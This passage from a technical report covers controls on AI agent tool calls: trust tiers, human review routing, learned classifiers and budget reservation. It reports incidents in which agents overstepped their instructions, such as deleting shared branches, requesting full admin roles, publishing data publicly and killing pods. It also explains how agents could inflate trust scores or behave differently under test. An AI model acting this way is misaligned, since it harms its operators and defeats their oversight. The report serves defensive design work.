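which is positive whenever *p* is below a third. An agent that fails one call in four gains 2.5 points per call. From the starting score of 500, it would reach the top tier, at 900, after about 160 calls. The calibration guide's cap of 50 points a day would slow this climb without reversing it. The toolkit's Rust package, *agentmesh 3.2.2*, subtracts 50 points for a failure by default, so the same agent would lose five points per call and sink. Before using such a scheme, an operator should work out the failure rate at which the score stops rising and ask whether that rate is acceptable.

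Microsoft's documents also differ on how an idle agent's score decays. Under the calibration guide, an agent with a score of 720 that does nothing for the 62 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning keeps all 720 points, because decay starts after a week. Microsoft's draft specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), subtracts two points an hour, which leaves the agent with 596, too few for the "trusted" tier. The Rust package multiplies scores by 0.95 every hour, which would leave about 30 if applied to the whole weekend with no lower limit.

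The toolkit maps scores to "privilege rings", named after the levels of access in a processor. In mosiddi's account, an agent needs 900 points for Ring 0, where it may change policies, 700 for Ring 1, where it may coordinate other agents, and 400 for Ring 2, where it may use standard tools. Agents with lower scores are in Ring 3, where they can only read inside a sandbox. New agents are supposed to start in Ring 3, but the draft specification's starting score of 500 would put them in Ring 2. The toolkit is still a public preview and operators can change all these numbers, so for now a score of 600 means little without the version and settings that produced it.

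### Looking the tier up

The gate should identify an agent by its key or credential and look up its tier in a registry that the agent can't write to. It must not rely on the agent's own claim, such as "I am a trusted agent", which has no more authority than any other model output. In AWS's design, the components that enforce the tier read it from a database on every call, which typically takes a few milliseconds.

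In OAP, a registry signs the agent's passport and the gate verifies the signature on each call, so an agent can't raise its own level. But a passport signed on Monday will still verify after a demotion on Tuesday, just as a revoked mandate will pass a gate that has an old revocation list. A live lookup is better for a tier that can fall at any moment.

Microsoft's draft specification shows how a developer could mistakenly rely on a self-reported tier. When two agents introduce themselves, the reply includes a field for the responding agent's own trust score. A signature on that reply would prove only that the agent reported the score. In the guide for MCP servers, the function that compares a score with a tool's threshold receives the score from whatever code calls it. Writing a file requires a score of 800 in the guide's example, so if a developer copies the score from the agent's message,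 any agent that reports 800 can write files. The developer has to fetch the score from the trust store instead.

If the registry doesn't respond, the gate should block the call. An operator who wants searches to continue during an outage could have the gate treat every agent as T1 until the registry is back.

Sub-agents need a tier as well. AWS gives a delegated action the lowest tier in the chain, so neither a T3 agent nor a T1 agent gains anything by passing an order to the other. The rule in Microsoft's calibration guide is less safe because it starts a sub-agent at 70% of its parent's score. A parent with 850 points could create a sub-agent with 595, which is enough to write data under the moderate settings, before the sub-agent has done anything.

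Some agents arrive with a record from another company's platform. ATEP makes such records portable but specifies that the receiving platform should treat them as advisory. It suggests a local probation of, for example, five sessions, which is very few if the agent will be spending money.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

An agent's record applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. AWS notes that an accurate agent can start to hallucinate after a prompt change or a model update. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions therefore triggers new tests on a separate copy of the agent. The tests include attempts to mislead the agent, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. If a released version later falls below the safety floor, the system demotes the agent and restores the last stable version.

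AWS has no rule that resets the tier when a new version passes. This seems inconsistent with starting every new agent at T1 regardless of its test results, because an agent with a different model is new in most important ways.

A stricter registry would store a hash of the model version, prompt and tool definitions next to the tier. If the running agent no longer matched the hash, the gate would put it back under supervision until it had a record of its own. But a firm that edits its prompt every week might never get an agent out of supervision. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the tests and keep the tier after a small wording change, but reset it after a change of model or a new tool that can spend money. The firm should also fix the exact model version where the provider allows this, because otherwise the model could change while the firm's own configuration stayed the same.

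Metere is stricter about skills. The operator sets a skill's verification level before the session starts, and nothing can raise it until the next session. If an agent tries to edit a loaded skill, a person has to approve or reject the edit, and the gate logs the attempt either way. An approved edit produces a new skill that needs verifying again. Metere also uses fixed levels rather than a continuous score, because an agent could argue for a series of small increases in a score, while a change of level is a single decision that someone can audit and reverse.

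Some changes show up only in what the agent does. Microsoft's draft specification compares the mix of actions in the past hour with the past 30 days, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another. An alert goes out above 0.5. Suppose the purchasing agent's calls are normally 90% searches and 10% orders, and in the past hour they were half and half. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

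0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

which just triggers the alert. At 40% orders it would be 0.31, and nothing would happen. The comparison also covers only the kinds of action. An agent that placed its usual number of orders at ten times the usual price would not set it off.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has made *n* calls without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives

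*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean record | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | ATEP's first promotion | 26% |
| 50 actions | AWS's scoring window | 5.8% |
| 200 sessions | ATEP's top tier | 1.5% |
| 3,000 calls | The purchasing agent's searches | 0.1% |

An agent that fails about one action in 17 can thus still have a perfect AWS window. The window is good at detecting that an agent has become worse, but it is too short to establish that failures are rare. An operator who needs to know whether they are rare should keep both the score and a longer count for each version of the agent.

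The bound applies only to calls of the same kind. Suppose the purchasing agent has made 3,000 clean calls, of which 2,940 were searches and 60 were orders for refundable goods. The upper bound is about 0.1% for searches and 3/60, or 5%, for refundable orders. There is no bound for non-refundable orders, because the agent has never placed one. To support "below 0.1%" for those, it would need 3,000 clean non-refundable orders, which would take 600 working days at five a day. For rare calls with serious consequences, a record will hardly ever be long enough to replace review.

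The calls also have to be independent. If an agent reorders the same printer paper from the same supplier 500 times, that is closer to one test than to 500. The firm also has to notice the failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*, so 3,000 calls with no detected failures support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

### Easy calls and special behaviour under test

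Tiers restrict what an agent can do, so its record doesn't represent how it would act with more access. An agent at T1 can only read, so the decision to let it write rests entirely on its reads. T2 partly solves this, because the agent makes writes while a person reviews the risky ones, and rejections count against it. But the agent has one score for everything it does, so a thousand searches can still outweigh a handful of bad orders. If the score covers only the last 50 actions, the bad orders also soon drop out.

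Microsoft's calibration guide has several rules against inflated scores. An agent can gain at most 50 points a day, needs seven days of observation before a promotion and loses points immediately for a violation. Production tasks count three times as much as others. Under these rules, an agent can still build its record entirely on easy work, but more slowly. The guide sets different thresholds for different actions, such as 500 for writing data and 700 for deploying software, but uses the same score for all of them. Separate records for each kind of call would be more informative, but there would be very little evidence about most agents' riskiest calls.

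Agents may also behave differently when tested, even without any intent to deceive, because test requests tend to be tidier than real ones. AWS's answer is to mix made-up cases with known correct outcomes, called honeypots, into a small share of live traffic. The system checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and used no forbidden ones. It ignores the wording of the reply, which varies from run to run.

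Honeypots are better evidence than a pre-release test, provided the agent can't tell them from real requests, but they are scarce. If 1% of 3,000 calls were honeypots and the agent passed all 30, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would still be about 10%.

The schemes' designers have published little evidence that the scores work. Neither AWS's post nor Microsoft's calibration guide includes data on whether agents with higher scores later fail less often. Comparing failure rates across tiers would not settle the question, because agents in higher tiers make riskier calls with less review. They might fail more often even if the scores were accurate, or have fewer recorded failures because less review catches fewer of them. A fair test would give agents from every tier the same calls, check the results the same way, and see whether their earlier scores predicted which agents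 failed.

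## Which calls go to a person

An agent in AWS's second tier can write on its own, but a person has to approve its high-risk calls, so the gate must be able to recognise them. Damaging calls will run without review if the definition of "high-risk" is too narrow, while a definition that is too broad sends reviewers so many harmless calls that they approve them without reading.

### What makes a call consequential

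Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The firm can return a refundable chair, but not a made-to-measure desk once the workshop has cut the wood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the approval system in the company's coding agent and gives an example adapted from its incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

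The size of the possible loss is separate from whether a call can be undone, because many irreversible calls, such as deleting a scratch file, do little harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The loss often has little to do with any price in the call. Making a customer database public, for example, costs nothing but exposes customers' data.

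Mistakes that affect outsiders are harder to put right. A firm can correct a wrong price in its own catalogue within a minute, but it can't recall an email that quotes the price to 4,000 customers. If an agent transfers $3,000 to a mistyped account number, the firm may wait weeks to get the money back, or never get it back.

Changing permissions also affects what actions are possible later. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Whoever received that role could have changed almost anything in the account without asking again.

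An agent that reads sensitive data may pass it on, even though reading changes nothing in the system that stores the data. In another Anthropic incident, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

The gate should also check whether anyone authorised this particular call. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. Doubt about authorisation makes a mistake more likely, rather than more serious as the other properties do. It is often easy to resolve. In this case, the user only had to say which job they meant.

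### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

Suppose an agent has a database tool called `run_query`. The tool reads one row when its argument is `SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE id = 12`, but deletes the whole table when its argument is `DROP TABLE suppliers`. A gate that checks only the tool's name has to either hold every lookup for human review or let the deletion through.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes the same point about arguments using Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many computers. A `scale` call changes how many copies of a program are running. Going from three copies to five is routine, but going to zero shuts the program down. Sometimes the risk also depends on facts that aren't in the arguments. Sending code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but sending it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's system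 checks whether the destination is public before the command runs.

*Trust Levels for Coding Agents*, a guide from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, recommends grading each tool by what it does, because one server often offers both a harmless search and a tool that writes to a database. This works for tools that do only one thing. A tool like `run_query` can both read and write, so the gate would have to interpret each query. That is difficult because even a query that looks read-only can change data. In PostgreSQL, for instance, a `SELECT` can call a function that deletes rows. It is safer to split the tool in two and give the reading half a database account that can't write, so that the database blocks the deletion even if the gate misclassifies the query.

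That isn't possible for a general-purpose tool such as a Python interpreter. Anthropic's classifier, a model that evaluates each call, instead examines the contents of any script the agent has written and treats a chain of commands as a single action. Catching harm that builds up over many small calls also requires a running total.

### How published schemes sort calls

*Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the code-hosting service GitLab, sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Podala Narasimha uses both the type of tool and the environment, which can be development, staging (where engineers rehearse a release) or production (which customers use). The last column of the table applies each scheme to a deletion in production.

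| Scheme | Classes | What happens to a call | A deletion in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* | Read, write, commit | It needs a mandate that covers its class | The sample settings count deleting a file as a write, so a mandate for writes is enough |
| GitLab | Read, write, delete | By default, reads run, while writes and deletions wait for the user | Waits for the user |
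| AWS | Autonomous, notify, approve | It runs, runs with a notice to the operator, or waits for approval | Waits for approval if it is irreversible |
| Podala Narasimha | Observe, propose, act and destructive, each in three environments | It depends on both the tool and the environment | Refused |

In Podala Narasimha's grid, reads and proposals run without approval in every environment. Direct changes run autonomously in development, run with a notice in staging, and wait for approval in production. Deletions need approval even in development.

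The sample settings in the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* list `fs.delete_*` among the writes, which is odd because commits include irreversible actions. An operator who copies the settings should move that pattern to the commits. The classes determine only which mandate a call needs, so the operator needs a separate rule for which calls go to a person.

By default, GitLab asks before both writing and deleting, so the distinction between them has no effect until an administrator changes a setting. According to its documentation, a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking, which is hard to reconcile with those defaults. Administrators would be wise to set a mode for every tool.

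AWS's medium-risk class is useful only if the operator can act on the notice in time. Someone might be able to reverse a configuration change an hour later, but not a sent email. AWS also leaves each operator to decide what counts as medium risk.

Including the environment is sensible, since engineers can usually rebuild a development system. But the gate has to determine the environment itself, because an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test one, which Anthropic lists among the common causes of dangerous calls. Podala Narasimha's sample policy identifies production by a `prod-` prefix in the name. It has no rule allowing restarts anywhere else, so it would refuse restarts in development that the grid allows, though this is at least safer than allowing restarts it should refuse. The paper reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

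GitLab, Podala Narasimha and the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* all put reads in the lowest class, no matter what data they return. Podala Narasimha compensates by having tools remove passwords and personal data from their results before the agent sees them. Without that safeguard, a gate should treat reading the payroll file as consequential.

### When to refuse instead

The gate should refuse some calls without sending them to a person. If the purchasing agent tries to order from an unlisted supplier, for example, the mandate doesn't cover the order, and a reviewer who approved it would be extending the mandate without the office manager's signature. If the office manager wants the order, she can issue a new mandate. AWS similarly recommends filtering out policy violations automatically, so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases.

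Refusal also makes sense when the agent has no good reason to make the call. For example, a purchasing agent never needs to delete the log of its own orders. The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode.

A third reason is that there may be a safer way to get the same result. Podala Narasimha's agents can't delete a production program directly, but they can propose the deletion in a pull request for an engineer to review and merge. The pull request leaves a history and the change can be rolled back, so little is lost by refusing the direct call.

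Refusals don't have to end the task. Anthropic's system returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. This prevents an agent from trying variations of a forbidden call indefinitely.

The order of the rules matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its refusal rules first and its permission rules second, and sends any call that matches neither to a person. Calls to a new tool therefore go to review until someone classifies the tool.

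### Safety Sentry: sorting calls by context

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose between executing a call, asking a person and refusing. Its inputs are the proposed call, the user's request, the earlier calls with their results, and any notes about the user's preferences.

To get training data, they ran agents on nine business applications, including an accounting system, a medical records system and a password manager, all filled with made-up records. They added cases from five public benchmarks. The combined set has 9,203 records, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing. Each record contains one proposed call and its context. They kept the email application's 198 records out of this set to test the model on an application absent from its training data.

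Two language models labelled each record using 14 criteria. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, where they report 92% human agreement with the labels.

| Label | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | A plain read; a single limited write; a target that earlier steps have made clear; a routine rename | List the files in a shared folder |
| Ask | A missing critical argument; unclear or second-hand authority; an irreversible, high-impact action; several possible targets; an unchecked assumption about the current state | Record an $18,000 payment that "some say" will arrive today |
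| Refuse | Leaking data; tampering with audit records; stealing credentials; harming a named person; disrupting the service | Cancel an overdue invoice so that it disappears from a report |

In the payment example, the call has a valid invoice number, amount and payment method, so a check of its arguments would find nothing wrong. It takes context to see that nobody has confirmed the payment.

Safety Sentry chose the right label for 91.0% of the test records. It asked a person about 5.1% of the calls it should have executed, and it executed 5.0% of the calls it should have asked about. It failed to refuse about 7% of the calls it should have refused. The best of the 18 untrained models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 72.7% right. Some of the others asked few needless questions only because they rarely asked at all. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked needlessly about 3.7% of safe calls but executed 58%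 of the calls that needed a question.

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled with the same criteria, while the other models got a short summary of them. On the unfamiliar email application, its accuracy fell to 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine records out of 198. It also asked needlessly about 16.5% of safe calls there, more than three times its usual rate.

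The test set also contains far more dangerous calls than most offices would produce. Only 38% of its records belong in the "execute" class. Suppose that 980 of an agent's 1,000 calls are safe and 20 need a question. At the measured error rates, Safety Sentry would ask about 49 of the safe calls and at most 19 of the other 20, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

An operator can adjust how often it asks. Once the model has ruled out refusal, it compares the probabilities of its other two labels and executes the call if

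*P*(execute) / (*P*(execute) + *P*(ask)) ≥ *τ*.

Raising the threshold *τ* produces more questions. The setting that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. But a higher threshold doesn't help when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong action. In one test case, a user passed on a colleague's claim that a third person had approved an administrator role. The model gave "execute" a probability of 0.892 and "ask" 0.073, so the ratio was 0.92, and the call would have run even with a threshold of 0.9.

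The right answer to the same call could differ depending on the user's preference notes. If the notes required passwords, the right answer for a public link without one was to ask. If the notes had cleared that document for outside readers, it was to execute. When Chen and colleagues added the notes to pairs of records like these, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 87.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Contradictory or outdated notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy more, from 87% to 81% on a set of 100 examples. A standing approval therefore belongs in the mandate, where the gate can check who signed it and whether it has expired.

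### Fixed rules and learned routing

Most products use a fixed rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some ask for approval whenever the agent uses a particular tool, while others follow a list the user has written. A few estimate the risk of the call or rely on the agent's own confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these into one rule that sends a call to a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit.

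The main advantage of fixed rules is predictability. An auditor can read them, the same call always gets the same answer, and no wording in an email can create an exception. They also run almost instantly, whereas Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per call.

Rules based on reversibility, cost and confidence can send minor calls to a person and let harmful ones through. Under the *Hitchhiker's Guide* rule, a $5 box of non-refundable pens goes to a person because the purchase is irreversible. An access grant might run without review if the agent is confident, because it can be revoked and costs nothing, even though someone could copy the whole customer list before it is revoked.

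A learned router can take account of such differences and of what the user asked for. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It also missed 9 of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate.

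Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a learned router will require. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

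A combination of fixed rules and a learned router seems best. Fixed rules can block what the agent must never do, hold a short list of calls that always need a person, and let harmless reads through. The router then handles the remaining calls but cannot overturn a fixed refusal or hold. Anthropic's system works roughly this way. According to the company, rules that deny a call or require asking a person apply before the classifier checks it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

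### When review is worth its cost

Neither approach settles how large a possible loss has to be before review is worthwhile. A simple cost comparison helps with that. Let

- *p* be the chance that the call is wrong,
- *q* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong call,
- *L* the loss if a wrong call runs,
- *c* the cost of the reviewer's time,
- *d* the cost of the delay,
- *f* the chance that the reviewer rejects a good call, and
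- *B* the value of a good call, which the firm loses if the call doesn't run.

If the gate lets the call run at once, the expected cost is *pL*. If it sends the call to a person, the firm pays for the review and the delay. It also bears the losses from wrong calls that the reviewer misses and the value of good calls that the reviewer rejects. The total is

*c* + *d* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *f*(1 − *p*)*B*.

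Review is cheaper when this total is less than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *q*)*L* from both sides gives the rule:

*qpL* > *c* + *d* + *f*(1 − *p*)*B*.

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is what review costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.5%, *q* is 0.6, *c* is $4, *d* is $2, *f* is 2% and *B* is $50. For a possible loss of $5,000, review prevents 0.6 × 0.005 × $5,000 = $15 of losses on average and costs about $7, so it saves money. For a possible loss of $500, review prevents only $1.50 on average for the same cost, so the gate should let the call run.

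The same method covers refusal. Refusing every such call costs (1 − *p*)*B*, the value of the good calls that never run.

| Possible loss | Run at once | Review | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2.50 | $8.00 | $49.75 | Run |
| $5,000 | $25.00 | $17.00 | $49.75 | Review |
| $50,000 | $250.00 | $107.00 | $49.75 | Refuse |

With these numbers, review becomes worthwhile when the possible loss reaches about $2,300, and refusal becomes cheaper than review at about $21,400. Refusal is cheaper for large losses because the reviewer misses 40% of the wrong calls, which is too many when each one costs $50,000. This supports Podala Narasimha's ban on production deletions. If an engineer can do the deletion by hand in a few minutes, *B* is just the value of those minutes.

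*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking data that software has extracted from documents. The condition leaves out delay and wrongly rejected items but leads to the same conclusion, that no single confidence threshold suits items with different losses. In the example above, review is worth its cost once *p* exceeds 2.3% for a $500 loss, 0.23% for a $5,000 loss and 0.023% for a $50,000 loss.

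*q* and *f* depend on the reviewers and on what they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people using a conventional approval prompt rejected 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of legitimate ones. With those rates and a possible loss of $5,000, reviewing a call prevents an expected $11.25 of losses and costs about $10.15, a net benefit of only about $1.10.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate. For the $5,000 call, the break-even point of 0.23% is about one mistake in 430 calls. An agent would need to make around 1,300 similar calls without a mistake before the operator could be reasonably confident that its failure rate was below that. A model's stated confidence can't replace this record. For example, Safety Sentry's probabilities estimate how likely a label is to fit the call, not how often such calls turn out to be mistakes.

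Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the error rate themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI reviewer how often the drafts it received contained errors. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so checking saved time on average when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near that rate. An operator who doesn't know the error rate can't use this threshold to decide whether to check.

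The rule also assumes that the harm from a mistake doesn't spread to later calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which it does. If *a* is the share of calls that run without review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed call and *β* the strength of the spread, the average cost per call is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

When *h* is less than *c*, a firm with no spread should review nothing. With spread, the cheapest share of calls to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), capped at 100%. If *h* is 30% of *c* and *β* is 1.5, that share is about 78%, so people should review roughly one call in five even though no single call seems to justify review.

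A gate could do this by holding a random sample of the calls it would otherwise allow. The sample would also give the operator an estimate of *p*. If *p* were 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 calls would contain about five mistakes, and reviewers who catch 60% of them would find about three. The operator would need to divide the number found by *q* to avoid underestimating *p*.

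## Reserving budget and mandate uses before the call runs

If the gate only sorts calls one at a time, an agent can place ten orders that are each too small to need review but together cost more than the firm intended to spend. To prevent this, the gate also keeps a running total and sets money aside before each call runs.

### What a budget can limit, and why the check comes first

A budget can cover anything the gate can count. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework for building agents that tracks model tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), tool calls and US dollars. Podala Narasimha adds a limit on the number of changes in a given period. That limit would stop an agent from restarting the same program every minute, even though restarts are free.

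Operators can't rely on agents to track their own budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models could predict, partway through a task, how much more of their budget they would need. Stronger agents weren't reliably better at predicting this. The correlation was about 0.35, though five models are too few for a precise figure.

A spending report comes too late to prevent an overrun. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In one, a user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days, and the largest loss was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone stopped the overrun before a user had paid. This is partly because people rarely report overruns that were stopped in time.

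Khan's tests are better evidence. He put agents in a retry loop with a cap of two cents and ran five existing control tools 30 times each. All five exceeded the cap every time. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call returned, so they let through one call too many. Khan's own library, which reserves the cost before each call, never exceeded the cap. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how each design behaves in this situation but little about how often overruns happen elsewhere. One extra call hardly matters when each costs a cent, but for the purchasing agent it could be a $500 order.

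### The budget rule

At any moment, the amount an agent can still commit is

available = cap − settled − reserved.

"Settled" is the actual cost of finished calls, and "reserved" is the money set aside for calls still in progress. The gate admits a call only if the call's highest possible cost does not exceed the available amount. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies the same rule to whole groups of agents.

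For example, the purchasing agent has a $900 budget for the day and is about to order a $150 keyboard set. The supplier charges up to $40 for delivery.

| Step | Settled | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | $0 | $0 | $900 |
| Reserve: the gate sets aside the highest possible cost, $190 | $0 | $190 | $710 |
| Run: the gate sends the order | $0 | $190 | $710 |
| Settle and release: delivery costs $30, so the gate records $180 and releases $10 | $180 | $0 | $720 |

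The rule keeps spending within the cap because settled and reserved money together can never exceed it. The gate adds a reservation only if it fits in the remaining budget, and settlement replaces the reservation with an actual cost that is the same or lower. This works only if every purchase goes through the gate, no call can cost more than the amount reserved for it, and the gate never reserves the same money for two calls.

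### Two orders at once

Suppose two $400 orders reach the gate at the same moment, when $720 is available. Both could be approved unless the gate checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step.

| Step | Separate check and reservation | One check-and-reserve step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads $720 for order A | The gate checks order A against $720 and reserves $400 |
| 2 | The gate reads $720 for order B | The gate checks order B against the remaining $320 and refuses it |
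| 3 | Both orders pass, and the gate reserves $400 twice | |
| Result | $800 of new orders, $80 over the cap | $400 of new orders, $320 still available |

In a relational database, a single conditional update can do both jobs:

`UPDATE budgets SET reserved = reserved + 400 WHERE id = 7 AND cap - settled - reserved >= 400`

The database locks the row while it applies the update, so it checks order B's condition against the balance remaining after order A. The gate sends the order if the update changes one row, and blocks it if the update changes no rows or the database doesn't respond.

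An agent can overspend even when the budget check comes before payment, unless the system also reserves the money. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, states that total spending can't exceed the budget if the policy check comes before settlement. But in the middle column of the table, both checks come before either payment, and the agent still overspends.

Khan reproduced the race with several sub-agents drawing on one counter. They exceeded the cap in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter, and never with one. His library uses the ownership rules of the Rust programming language so that a program with this mistake doesn't compile. A correct lock limits spending just as well, so the library's advantage is that it protects against a developer forgetting the lock.

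In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming one charge took only 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test ran in memory on a single machine. A real gate has to save each reservation to disk, and gates in several places have to keep their balances in sync. A firm could avoid that coordination by splitting a $900 budget evenly between two gates, but then neither gate could admit a $460 order, even if nothing had been spent.

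### Calls with no known price

If a call has no fixed price, the gate needs an upper limit from another source, such as the seller. Canton (2026), in *Who told the agent it could spend?*, describes paid tools that use x402, a payment standard for web requests. The agent's first call returns a price instead of a result. The agent's wallet, software that holds its funds and spending rules, checks the price against those rules, and the agent then repeats the call with proof of payment.

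In Canton's example, the agent calls `pay_invoice` with an invoice number. The returned price is the provider's fee for using the tool, and the invoice is a separate payment. A gate that reserved only the fee might set aside a few cents for a $4,000 payment. The call doesn't include the invoice amount, so the gate has to look it up before reserving the right sum.

For calls to a language model, the gate can estimate the maximum cost from the length of the input and the limit on the output. A cautious estimate reserves money the call won't use. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. If it reserves five times the cost, the gate refuses a $1 call when only $4 is left. A method that adapts to earlier calls reserves about twice the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly nearly eliminates the excess but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

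These estimates fail for reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Providers bill for that text, and Khan warns that the ordinary output limit doesn't cap it. The operator has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning.

If a call costs more than its reservation, the gate should record the full amount, even if that makes the available balance negative. Recording only the reserved amount would hide the overspend. If there is no upper limit, the gate should refuse the call or hold it until a person sets one.

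### Failures, timeouts and retries

A failed call can still cost money, so the gate should release a reservation only when it has evidence that the money wasn't spent.

| What the gate knows about a $400 order | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The gate never sent the order | Release $400 |
| The supplier rejected the order and charged nothing | Release $400 |
| The supplier accepted the order and charged $390 | Settle $390 and release $10 |
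| The gate sent the order but got no reply | Keep the $400 reserved until it learns the outcome |

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies similar caution to crashes. After a restart, the software must not treat a missing reply as proof that the call failed, or simply send the call again. If the provider supports it, the software can look up the transaction. Otherwise the outcome stays marked as unknown, and the system can flag the task for attention.

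Khan's library counts the whole reservation for a failed call as spent, which is simpler but wastes budget. Mohammadi suggests letting old reservations expire when money runs short. Expiry is safe if the gate never sent the order, but if the supplier received it and the reply got lost, the agent could spend the same $400 twice.

An agent can also pay twice when it retries a payment. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request, so that the seller can recognise the repeat and return the original result. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) generates artificial payment traffic using parameters measured in production. In that traffic, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of the failures, and only 35% of the retries reuse the key. The benchmark counts the other retries as double payments, which makes about 92 per 1,000 payments.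 This is an upper estimate for real traffic if some of those first payments really did fail. In ten tests of *APEX*, a repeated key always returned the original payment token, but that is a very small sample.

### Counting the uses of a mandate

A mandate can limit how many times an agent may use it, and that count is open to the same race as the money. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* handles it in one database transaction:

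1. Lock the store against other changes.
2. Look up the identifier of the tool call. If the store has already counted this call, return the original receipt without counting it again.
3. For a transaction mandate, record its nonce, a random value that ties the mandate to one session. If the store already contains that value, refuse the call.
4. Compare the number of uses with the limit, and refuse the call if the agent has reached it.
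5. Add one to the count, record the use and release the lock.

The tool call's identifier serves as the idempotency key, so the agent doesn't lose a second use if the connection drops and the software retries the order.

However, the lookup in step 2 compares only the identifier. If a fault gave a new order the identifier of an old one, the gate would return the old receipt and leave the count unchanged. Storing a hash of the arguments with each use would let the gate detect the mismatch. The gate should also create the identifiers instead of accepting them from the agent.

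The draft recommends passing the identifier on to the tool but doesn't require it. Without the identifier, the supplier can't recognise a retry. A single-use mandate could then pay for two orders while the store records only one use.

#### What happens in a crash

Assay counts the use before it sends the call. If the gate crashes between those two steps, the agent loses a use without buying the chairs. If Assay counted the use after the call instead, a crash just after the purchase would leave the mandate looking unused, and the agent could buy the chairs again. For purchases, losing a use is better than buying twice, because the office manager can issue another mandate.

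The draft requires the gate to record a decision for every call, including calls that fail. A recorded use with no matching decision therefore suggests a crash, and Assay's audit tool warns about it. But the warning can't show whether the crash came before or after the order reached the supplier. Someone has to ask the supplier, or the gate has to retry with the same key and rely on the supplier to recognise it.

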